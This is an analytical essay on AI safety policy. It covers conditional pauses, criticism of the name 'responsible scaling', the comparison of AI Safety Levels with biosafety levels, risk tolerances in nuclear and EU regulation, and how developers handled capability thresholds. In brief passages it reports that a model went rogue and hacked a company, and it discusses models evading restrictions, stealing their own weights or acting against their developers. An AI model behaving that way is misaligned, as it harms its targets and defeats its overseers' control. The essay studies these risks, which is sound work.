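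People can also disagree about the conditions for resuming, as a conflict over Anthropic's Claude Fable model showed in June 2026. According to *AI #173*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the Trump administration said the model could return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round its restrictions. Mowshowitz thought this was impossible because the skill that lets a model write secure code cannot be separated finely enough from the skill that helps an attacker. In his view, Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or broadly remove the model's ability to code. The episode concerned the deployment of one model, but it shows that those who impose a condition for resuming may consider it a routine fix while others think it amounts to a permanent ban.

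### What did the sceptics accept?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is a useful test of Karnofsky's prediction because he expects AI to change the world gradually, over decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation, he discussed early warnings with Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who fears much faster change. They considered a randomised trial in which AI enabled ordinary high school students to make smallpox, and Cotra asked whether he would support a pause while people fixed the weaknesses.

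Narayanan first said he would rather screen the materials needed to make a virus and check buyers' identities, and called a pause one of the least effective responses. When Cotra pressed him on what to do about AI in the meantime, he said he "could see some version of a pause being warranted". He required compelling evidence from trials and a reason to believe that a pause would keep the capability from attackers, which it would not do if freely downloadable models were nearly as good as the leading ones.

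This is a real concession from the side Karnofsky hoped to win over. But Narayanan's condition requires that the pause be effective as well as that the model be dangerous. He also opposed restricting downloadable models in advance based on speculative risks, although Cotra pointed out that without such restrictions a later pause might come too late to work.

He proposed warning signs of his own. In cybersecurity, he would consider where to slow AI development if more capable AI shifted the balance from defenders to attackers. He wanted researchers to measure this with repeated contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the American defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016 and, as far as he knew, never repeated. He also said he would change his views substantially if AI companies began letting their systems make decisions across very broad areas, including moving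 significant sums of money.

Later that year Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor wrote an essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with three forecasters who think AI could surpass top humans within a decade. All five agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should regularly examine their models, and governments should watch for rapid AI progress made in secret, but they did not set a condition for stopping. They also thought AI might soon match or beat human experts on most existing tests. Narayanan and Kapoor denied that this would show that AI could do the corresponding jobs, while the forecasters treated some of the tests as important evidence that AI could soon automate AI research.

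A harder test came in September 2026, when Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He had found a pause unconvincing in 2023 because, as he now explained in remarks reported by The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. His change of position fits the idea that evidence can move people towards restraint, though he had never been a sceptic about the danger. He also wanted less than a halt. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes Altman, who supported him, as saying that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'".

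Several opponents of a coordinated slowdown accepted in principle that a company might need to pause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told companies to "run as fast as you can" but to stop and get things right if they felt that a product or the company was out of control, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*. Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the slowdown but said Meta had delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were genuinely dangerous, without seeking special treatment from regulators.

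These statements support only a weak form of Karnofsky's prediction. Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks left the decision to the companies and, as reported, none named a test result that would require a company to stop. Karnofsky wanted a coalition to build a regulated pause, which would go much further.

Others rejected the premise. Trump called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax". *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry argued that language models are not AI at all, so there is no AI to slow down. By the logic of the 5 per cent example, people this sceptical should see almost no downside to a conditional pause. But Burry also thought a slowdown would favour established companies, and Trump thought it would help China. They were responding to a call for immediate slowing, so their objections are imperfect evidence of how they would view a conditional rule. Still,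 the objections reveal a downside that the example leaves out, because any rule gives somebody power over competitors even if its threshold is never reached.

Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reported that Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits negotiated by the leading AI companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed independent auditors, and Zuckerberg wanted a larger and more varied group of evaluators. Support for measuring the danger extended well beyond the people who wanted to slow down, but there was much less agreement on what should be required after a bad result.

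Narayanan's cybersecurity trigger shows how much work remains on measurement alone. Weeks before this debate, the public learned that OpenAI's AI had gone rogue and hacked another company. Someone worried about AI could reasonably treat that as the warning sign. But Narayanan's standard is whether attackers are gaining on defenders overall, which the incident would not settle. His proposed contests would measure that.

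## Do the words "responsible scaling" and the safety levels make scaling look safer than it is?

Far more people hear the name of a policy than read the policy, and some critics think the name alone does harm. Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2023) in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, objected that "responsible scaling" implies the outcome of a safety test before anyone has run it. A company tests a model to find out whether it can safely build a more powerful one. If the policy governing the test already calls the next step scaling, readers will assume the company is going to scale.

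Campos had spent months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and had worked on AI standards for European and international bodies. He proposed the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which leaves the outcome open and makes clear that nobody is forcing the company. He also wanted every such policy to carry a warning that companies had made these commitments on their own during a race, could not show that the commitments were enough to manage catastrophic risks, and did not recommend them as public policy.

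The last part of that warning would have contradicted Hubinger's plan for governments to turn the companies' policies into law. He replied that he found the post very frustrating. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but thought the real question was whether putting them into law would make better regulation easier to get later, and he expected it would. He did not discuss the name.

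### Which word is the problem?

One commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* objected to the word "scaling" but not to "responsible". The commenter argued that if a company has a policy for doing something responsibly, people will assume that it can be done responsibly and that the company will keep doing it. The commenter preferred "responsible training and deployment policy" because developers clearly can train and deploy some models responsibly.

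Others wanted to keep "scaling" and drop "responsible". According to *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online discussion, James Payor thought "AGI (artificial general intelligence) Scaling Policy" would be more honest. A contributor to the discussion would have liked METR to recommend plain "scaling policies" and then advise companies on which ones were responsible. The contributor thought the full name suggested three things that seemed false: that responsible scaling is clearly possible, that an AI company should keep scaling by default, and that whether a company behaves responsibly depends mainly on how fast it scales.

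The objection to the word "scaling" is valid but limited. METR and Anthropic both wrote that a developer might have to stop scaling, but readers couldn't tell that from the name "responsible scaling policy". Similarly, a bank with a responsible lending policy may refuse many loans, but nobody reading the policy's title would imagine that the bank might stop lending altogether.

"Scaling" also covers more than most readers will guess. METR defined it as taking AI capabilities beyond what anyone has seen before, and included improvements in tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so a company could scale in this sense without ever training a larger model. Assuming that scaling will continue therefore means assuming that nearly every kind of AI progress will continue.

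Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind the policies, partly agreed with the critics. Even the tenfold cut in risk he hoped for would leave a lot of risk, and he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not "responsible". He thought it would be bad if the name gave people a false sense of security, or seemed intended to, whether about catastrophe or about AI's wider effects on society. He concluded that the name might not be the right one, though he cared more about what the policies required.

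He also liked the term because a developer that claims to act responsibly has to defend that claim, and people can criticize it when it doesn't act responsibly. If the policies were called "voluntary safety commitments", a company would only have to show that it had made some commitments.

Christiano's argument works only if critics can show that the claim is false. There is no agreed measure of responsibility, and a company accused of acting irresponsibly can answer that it followed its responsible scaling policy. Campos complained that Anthropic's policy called some dangers "unlikely" without giving a probability. The argument is stronger for a specific promise, such as a date for a test, than for the word "responsible" in a policy's title.

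Another commenter under Christiano's post predicted that the public would hear the name as "It's maximally safe to keep pushing ahead with AI", when in the commenter's view companies were taking huge risks because politicians had failed to coordinate. Later in the same thread, someone warned against telling people that a pause would be ideal in theory while recommending something else in practice, because it is notoriously hard to convey nuance to the general public. But if the public misses nuance, it will also miss a policy's conditions, and the name will matter more.

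### Other names for the same thing

The phrase had some official support early on. METR's 2023 text cited a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, as discussions of responsible scaling.

Most of the industry chose names without the word "scaling", such as OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" and Google DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework". At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", which is close to the name Campos had asked for. A company may not want to adopt a competitor's term, so these choices do not show that anyone shared his objection. Anthropic kept the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" through every revision up to version 3.4 in July 2026.

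OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept building more powerful models under policies without "scaling" in their names, so the phrase "responsible scaling" probably isn't what made this acceptable inside or outside those companies. If the critics are right that the policies reassure people, most of that reassurance must come from something the policies have in common.

### The comparison with biosafety levels

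A second label, Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), borrows from the American government's well-known biosafety levels (BSLs), which set out precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* gives examples: level 1 is for organisms that do not infect healthy adults, level 2 for moderate hazards such as HIV, and level 3 for potentially lethal diseases that people can catch by breathing, such as Covid-19. Level 4 adds diseases with no available vaccine or treatment.

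In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) put a language model from 2018, or a system that only plays chess, at level 1. It put its own Claude 2 at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had low-level abilities to act on their own.

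| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels |
|---|---|---|
| What a level refers to | Laboratory precautions, matched to known organisms | In 2023, safeguards and, informally, the models that needed them; since October 2024, safeguards only |
| Who sets it | American health agencies publish the standard, and laboratories assess their work against it | Anthropic, whose board approves changes |
| Who inspects | Federal inspectors, for laboratories with the most dangerous listed organisms; elsewhere mainly the institution's own committee | Anthropic's staff, and outside reviewers whom the company commissions |
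| Knowledge of the hazard | Usually a record of how the organism spreads and what it does to people | Tests of a system that nobody has built before |
| Highest level | Fixed at level 4 | Open-ended; level 4 undefined when the policy began |

Two ideas carry over well from biosafety levels to AI. The first is that more dangerous material requires stricter precautions, and the second is that a hazard can move down a level. A commenter under Vaniver's post noted that it makes sense to move a pathogen down once a treatment exists. Anthropic likewise allowed a model to move down if society's defences improved, but it did not allow a company to relax its precautions because competitors had released equally dangerous models. Another commenter, who had worked with level 3 laboratories, thought the metaphor was good but complained that voluntary commitments might let policymakers look as though they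 had acted.

The two systems also share a purpose. Biosafety rules exist so that scientists can work with dangerous organisms, and Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. That statement supports critics who see a presumption in favour of continuing.

The biggest difference between biosafety levels and AI safety levels is that a virologist usually knows which virus is going into the laboratory, while an AI developer learns what it has made by testing it. At the British AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared the problem to a new model of car that might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic conceded that the higher levels covered systems nobody had built, and that following the policy would involve "building the airplane while flying it".

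Biologists also wrote their rules after the work had begun. Laboratories had handled deadly organisms for decades before American agencies published the four biosafety levels in a common manual in 1984, so biologists had a long record of accidents and infections to learn from. A developer preparing for a model that might cause human extinction cannot gather a record like that.

According to Vaniver, biologists assign samples from outer space, whose hazards are unknown, to biosafety level 4 by default, under rules stricter than any existing level 4 laboratory could meet. Anthropic's first policy instead kept a new model at the company's own level 2 unless tests found warning signs. In October 2024 the company moved partway towards the biologists' approach by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

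A second difference is that a high-containment laboratory succeeds if the pathogen never gets out, whereas Anthropic sells the public access to its models. The company's level 3 covers both protecting a model's weights from theft and offering the model to the public, some of whom will try to get around its restrictions. Only protecting the weights is much like containment in a laboratory.

The number can also mislead people about how strong the protection is. The 2023 standard for level 3 was that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could not do so without significant expense. Campos argued that this left a significant chance of theft by Russia or China, and said he knew of no supporter of the policies who denied it. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard, reasoning that the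 weapons threat it had in mind was more likely to come from a general way around the model's restrictions than from stolen weights. Anthropic published these limits, but someone who hears "level 3" and thinks of a sealed laboratory will not guess them.

The name "safety level" is confusing. A model at level 3 has stronger safeguards than one at level 2 because it is more dangerous, and it is safer overall only if those safeguards more than offset the added danger.

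Anthropic has since given up much of the comparison with biosafety levels. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level in advance, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. By 2026 it was using the levels only to describe the safeguards on existing models. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so for those it describes the sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This approach probably reflects what the company knows more accurately, but it removes the most reassuring feature of the biosafety system, which is that the precautions for the next level are already written down.

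### The "safe region" graph

METR's 2023 text included a graph that showed protective measures staying ahead of dangerous capabilities, with an area marked "Safe region". METR called the graph a rough illustration, and the caption described what the policies aim to do.

Campos thought the graph oversold responsible scaling policies. METR had not argued that the future would look the way the graph showed, and he said many people in AI safety did not expect it to. He expected language models to reach a level of risk that nobody could manage in the foreseeable future. He also thought nobody could seriously claim to have reached "sufficient protective measures" without a numerical measure of the risk.

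Campos gave an example from Anthropic's policy. The company had set out its level 3 safeguards while it was still working out how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. He asked what would happen if that work produced an alarming number, and doubted that the company would scrap its safeguards and stop for two years.

Given the caption, METR can't fairly be accused of forecasting, and it warned in the same text that some capabilities would need protections far beyond anything available. But a graph of an aim looks just like a graph of a prediction, and people remember pictures better than captions. METR could have added a second graph in which capabilities catch up with protections and development stops. A responsible scaling policy would make the most difference in that case, and readers who saw both graphs would have understood that a developer could leave the safe region.

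### What "light" cigarettes show about labels

The people arguing about the name relied on their own sense of how others would hear it, and none cited an experiment. The best-known example of a label changing how people judged a danger comes from tobacco.

Companies sold cigarettes as "light" and "low tar" based on a machine test. The machine took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, and manufacturers could lower the reading by putting tiny ventilation holes in the filter. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes, so they took in far more tar than the machine had measured.

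Many smokers nevertheless believed that light cigarettes were less harmful than regular ones. The European Union banned terms like "light" from 2003, and the United States did so from 2010, because they were misleading.

This suggests that a single word can lower people's estimate of a serious danger, which makes the critics' first step more plausible. But renaming the policies might not solve the problem, since "safety commitments" might reassure people as much as "responsible scaling".

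Applying the evidence on "light" cigarettes to AI policy takes some caution. Smokers see a pack many times a day and have a personal reason to believe that their brand is less harmful, while a minister has advisers who can read the policy and hears from campaigners who dispute it. The smokers' mistaken belief also doesn't show that the word "light" kept anyone smoking who would otherwise have quit, and the later steps of the critics' charge require that kind of effect.

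An experiment could test whether the name itself makes scaling look safer. Researchers would give randomly chosen groups the same one-page summary of a policy under different titles, such as "Responsible Scaling Policy", "Voluntary Safety Commitments", "AGI Scaling Policy" and a plain "Policy on Advanced AI". Another group would read only about the company's models, with no mention of a policy. Everyone would estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say whether the company should be allowed to build a more powerful model. Those who read the summary would also answer a factual question about whether the policy could ever require the company to stop.

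If half the people in one group approved of further scaling, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference. They could feasibly recruit that many from the general public. Legislators and their staff matter more to the argument but are much harder to recruit, and with 150 in each group the experiment would probably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. A second version could test the safety levels by telling some people that a model has "ASL-3 safeguards" and telling others what those safeguards would and would not prevent.

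If "Responsible Scaling Policy" reassured people more than the plain title did, changing the name would help. If every title reassured people by about the same amount, relative to hearing of no policy, critics would have to object to companies publishing such policies rather than to the name.

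## How much risk do the policies accept, and do they say so?

Companies that run dangerous plants usually follow a standard process called risk management. They set a limit on how much risk they will accept, list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each possibility is, reduce the risks to within that limit, keep monitoring them, and report to the people exposed. The limit, which risk managers call a risk tolerance, combines a severity of harm with a probability, as in "no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people".

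In an October 2023 post, Campos objected to the name "responsible scaling", but mainly argued that the policies borrow from this sequence and skip its first step. METR and Anthropic had named some dangers, designed tests and listed safeguards, but had not stated what level of risk the safeguards had to achieve.

| Step | What an organisation does | What Campos found in the 2023 policies |
|---|---|---|
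| Set a tolerance | Declares the probability and severity of harm it will accept | Capability thresholds, with no probability of harm |
| Identify | Searches systematically for everything that could go wrong | A few chosen dangers, with little on how several abilities might combine |
| Assess | Estimates how likely and how severe each risk is | Tests of what a model can do |
| Treat | Reduces each risk until it is within the tolerance | Detailed safeguards, tied to no level of risk |
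| Monitor | Checks that the assessment still holds | Capability tests, which he thought belonged at this step |
| Report | Tells the people exposed how much risk they are running | Anthropic's promise to report after deployment, when people had already run much of the risk |

Campos based the comparison on ISO 31000, a general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization. METR had asked developers which observations would show that further scaling was unsafe, whereas under ISO 31000 an organisation should specify the amount and type of risk it may take, and how it will define and measure likelihood. Campos said that risk managers from the medical device industry considered the ISO standards extremely weak, so in his view the policies failed to meet even a weak standard. He also objected to METR's exception for developers with dangerous rivals.

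ISO 31000, however, lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A company could declare a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe acceptable and still have completed the step that Campos found missing. Following the standard would not by itself have made Anthropic's models safer, but outsiders would have known how much risk the company was prepared to accept and could have objected.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

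METR had suggested a threshold for models that could make most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing a biological weapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be fine if a model did this for only 10 per cent of those people. He thought nobody could answer without a limit on acceptable risk, such as "a 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity".

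He had the same difficulty with Anthropic's statement that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world or to steal its own weights. He wanted to know whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found the higher figures alarming, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000. If the unlikely event happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

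A hypothetical case shows why it matters that the policies leave out how much risk the developer will tolerate. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if the model helps freely, and no chance otherwise. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 2 per cent. A filter that denies help to 95 per cent of these people lowers it to 0.1 per cent. That is low enough for a developer that tolerates a 1 per cent chance per year, which would need to stop only half of them. But it is ten times too high for a developer that tolerates 1 in 10,000, which would need to stop 99.5 per cent. Testing the model's knowledge of biology cannot show which filter is enough, because that also depends on the risk the developer tolerates.

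Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely a level 3 model was to cause human extinction in a given year, given how well developers could measure models' abilities at the time. He reported answers above 1 per cent and as high as 5 per cent. He did not say how many people he had asked, and people who worry about AI were probably overrepresented among his contacts. A few years without extinction would not prove these estimates wrong, because even at 5 per cent a year, extinction in any one year is unlikely.

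### Small risks over many models

A developer that judges one model at a time can also miss how risks accumulate. If each new generation of models carries an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over twelve generations is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 per cent. At 1 in 10,000 per generation, it is about 0.12 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, a developer would have to keep the risk from each generation below about 1 in 1,200.

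These figures are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out a lot. Later models will probably be more capable of causing harm than earlier ones, though safeguards may also improve. Several companies are building such models, and if four of them each produced twelve generations at 1 per cent per generation, the total risk would rise to about 38 per cent. But the chances may not be independent. If the 1 per cent mainly reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a particular training method keeps models under control, a method that works on one generation will probably work on the next, and the total could stay close to 1 per cent. The calculation also omits any catastrophes that AI might prevent.

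A tolerance therefore has to specify a period and the dangers it covers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American rocket launches. Regulators used to limit the risk from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, but later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI developer that checks biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action against separate thresholds would need a similar combined limit, because a model could stay just within each threshold and still exceed an acceptable level of risk overall.

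### How nuclear regulators set their limits

Campos's main example of an industry that states its limits was American nuclear power. He quoted a passage saying that reactor designs must have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage. Regulators do use that figure, but less strictly than the passage suggests. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the commissioners in 1990 called the figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging their regulations. They told staff not to impose such figures as requirements, because risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

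Core damage can also occur without a catastrophe, because the containment building around a reactor may still hold the radioactive material in, as it largely did at Three Mile Island in 1979. The 1 in 10,000 figure is therefore not directly comparable to an estimate of the chance that AI kills large numbers of people.

In 1986 the Commission adopted its main goals, which it expressed in terms of harm to people. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A similar goal limits cancer deaths among people within ten miles. The Commission also proposed a guideline of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The figure for core damage is older. In 1980 the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety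 proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per year for large-scale melting of the fuel, and in 1990 the commissioners made that figure subsidiary to their broader goals.

A dangerous capability in an AI model is rather like a damaged reactor core: it is serious and can be tested for, but more has to go wrong before anyone is harmed. The nuclear regulators eventually published both a technical benchmark and the level of harm they would accept, whereas in 2023 the AI developers had published only the technical benchmark.

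Defenders of the AI policies can point out that nuclear regulators took decades to say how much risk they would accept. In a 1956 letter, the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Congress that it would reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but didn't define that minimum. It relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor until 1975, and official interest in numerical goals grew after the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission settled on its goals in 1986, 30 years after the letter.

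This precedent helps the AI developers less than it seems to. During those 30 years, a government agency decided whether the protections were adequate, not the company that wanted to build the reactor. The worst AI accident might also leave nobody able to write better rules.

Publishing a risk tolerance could also make scaling look more acceptable, although some critics think it would stop the policies from having that effect. The Commission chose 0.1 per cent for its nuclear goals partly because it was low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern" about living there. A low number from an AI company could reassure the public more than the vague word "acceptable" does now, whether or not the company could back it up. If a company thought it was running a 1 per cent risk, publishing that number would probably alarm people, so the company has a reason not to publish it.

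### The case for measuring capabilities instead

Defenders of capability thresholds can point out that nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities well. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, largely concede this. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Testers can measure a model's capabilities with much less uncertainty.

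A false risk estimate might be worse than none. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that must get its estimate below a limit can exploit the uncertainty to reach the result it wants, which then has "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest giving different assessors different parts of the problem, so that no single assessor can easily manipulate the overall estimate. For a biological attack, one would estimate the chance that an attacker finds a workable idea, another the chance of obtaining the materials, and others the chances of producing, preparing and releasing the weapon.

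They also point out that leaving out likelihood can make a policy too strict. A company that asks only whether a capability could cause a disaster may set its threshold too low, because it ignores factors that make disaster less likely, such as attackers lacking access to the model or society having strengthened its defences. So the omission alone is not enough to conclude that developers are accepting too much risk.

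Campos anticipated the objection that AI risks are too poorly understood to estimate. In risk management, he wrote, "we don't know" counts as a failure, because the less people understand a system, the less they can rule out. Nuclear engineers faced poorly understood and very uneven risks in the 1970s, he noted, and learned to estimate them by trying. For AI, he wanted an independent body to choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with no conflicts of interest. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals a level 3 model, the chance that somebody then uses it to build biological weapons, and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the tests for level 4 trigger an alarm.

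Such a panel could probably say something useful about theft, because industrial espionage has a long record. It would have much more trouble with a model that acts against its makers' intentions. The engineers who studied reactors could combine the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI researchers have no comparable set of components with known failure rates.

But the difficulty of estimating a risk is a poor reason not to declare a tolerance, because a tolerance is a decision about how much danger one may impose on other people and doesn't require the evidence that an estimate does. A developer could say it would not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a million people, and admit in the same document that it could not yet show it met this limit. Legislators would learn more from that admission than from a promise to keep risk acceptable.

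Hubinger's reply to Campos did not defend the policies' lack of a risk tolerance, because he did not think anybody's support for the policies depended on whether they were sufficient. He thought the decisive question was whether weak rules make stronger ones easier to pass, and there they disagreed about timing. Campos thought there was too little time to revise regulations before the risk became severe. Hubinger expected many more opportunities, because governments would keep returning to AI as its economic importance grew.

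This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to abandon the policies, but it supports the first step in the critics' argument, that publishing a policy presents the risk as manageable. Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's first policy, conceded that it was insufficient. Readers would not have known this from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which still promised to keep risks below acceptable levels.

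### Using a tolerance without relying on it

Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise. A company would decide how much risk of a given harm was too much, and then trace how a model might lead to that harm. It would use the result to help decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards. It would still rely mainly on capability tests for everyday decisions, because risk estimates are too unreliable to use alone. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the decision.

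Other industries offer several models for such a limit but no obvious number to copy. American aviation rules allow no more than a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing safely. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The yearly probability that regulators accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

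The British approach would correct a weakness of capability thresholds, which let a developer proceed with no further duty to reduce risk once it has installed the required safeguards. The British rule requires an operator in the middle range of risk to keep looking for affordable ways to lower it.

A risk tolerance for AI would also need a baseline. Regulators often count only the risk that an activity adds to existing dangers. If developers did the same and took their competitors' expected models as given, each could argue that its own model added little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expected the others to. They think regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate bodies to set the tolerance.

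### The European duty to define acceptable risk

The European Union has come closest to making developers take the step that Campos found missing. Its AI Act regulates providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models applied from August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later.

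The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a company to write down and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must also leave a safety margin in case testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities or attackers get round the safeguards.

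This follows the sequence Campos described, but companies can still avoid giving a number. They must normally define their risk levels by what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm separately, but can do so in words. One example in the code pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", so a company may still use "unlikely", the word Campos objected to.

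The companies also choose how much risk to accept. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) stresses that they must at least choose in advance, so that they cannot relax their standards just before releasing a model. Companies must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and a detailed justification for each model, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The effect of this requirement will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a justification.

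### What the companies have disclosed

None of the three leading developers stated an acceptable probability of catastrophe in the 2025 versions of their policies. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It promised safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but without a probability, "sufficiently" can mean almost anything. Google DeepMind said it would show that it had reduced the risks to "manageable levels" before releasing a model that had reached one of its thresholds.

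Anthropic's approach has changed more. As GovAI explained, the first version of Anthropic's policy listed the safeguards the company considered necessary to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, so its risk tolerance was implicit in the list. Since February 2026, the policy has relied on regular Risk Reports. These shift attention from the model's capabilities to the risk itself, which is a step toward what Campos wanted.

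Descriptions of the risk are still imprecise, as the wording of an earlier report shows. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4 might act against the company's intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, and explained its reasoning at length. This is more candid than calling the risk acceptable. But "very low" could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance or a 1 in a million chance, and most people would feel very differently about the two if the harm were a global catastrophe.

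In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers can find mistakes in the company's reasoning about how large a risk is, but they cannot check whether the risk is within the company's limit unless the company has set one.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Flexibility helps when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, and a company tied to an outdated list of safeguards may waste effort on the wrong dangers. But Koessler and colleagues argue for risk tolerances partly because a company sets them before it knows the result, which makes it harder to conclude afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.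 A company can keep its safeguards flexible and still commit in advance to how much risk it will accept.

SaferAI, the organisation that Campos founded, assessed the developers' risk management in 2025 and found that the lack of a numerical risk tolerance was among the most common faults. Anthropic scored highest with 35 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent, while Google DeepMind received 20 per cent. SaferAI is independent of the companies, but its criteria come from the same view of risk management as Campos's post, so the low scores are not separate evidence that he was right about what a policy needs. A company that considers numerical tolerances meaningless would lose marks for omitting them, however carefully it had handled the danger.

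## What have developers done when a model crossed a threshold?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced models that reached, or may have reached, a threshold in their policies. In nearly every case, the company released the model after safeguards were in place, sometimes only to selected users.

OpenAI's framework sets two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that a High model in cybersecurity can write working attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, or can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when told only the goal. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological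 weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel weapons.

| Date | Model | Threshold or ability | Main safeguards | Delay and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Possible help with weapons, so AI Safety Level 3 | Filters on weapons questions; stronger protection of the weights | Released with the safeguards in place |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High in biology | Training to refuse; monitoring of conversations | Released |
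| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Monitoring for misuse; vetted access for security work | Released |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Strong cybersecurity abilities | Access for selected organisations only | No general release at launch |
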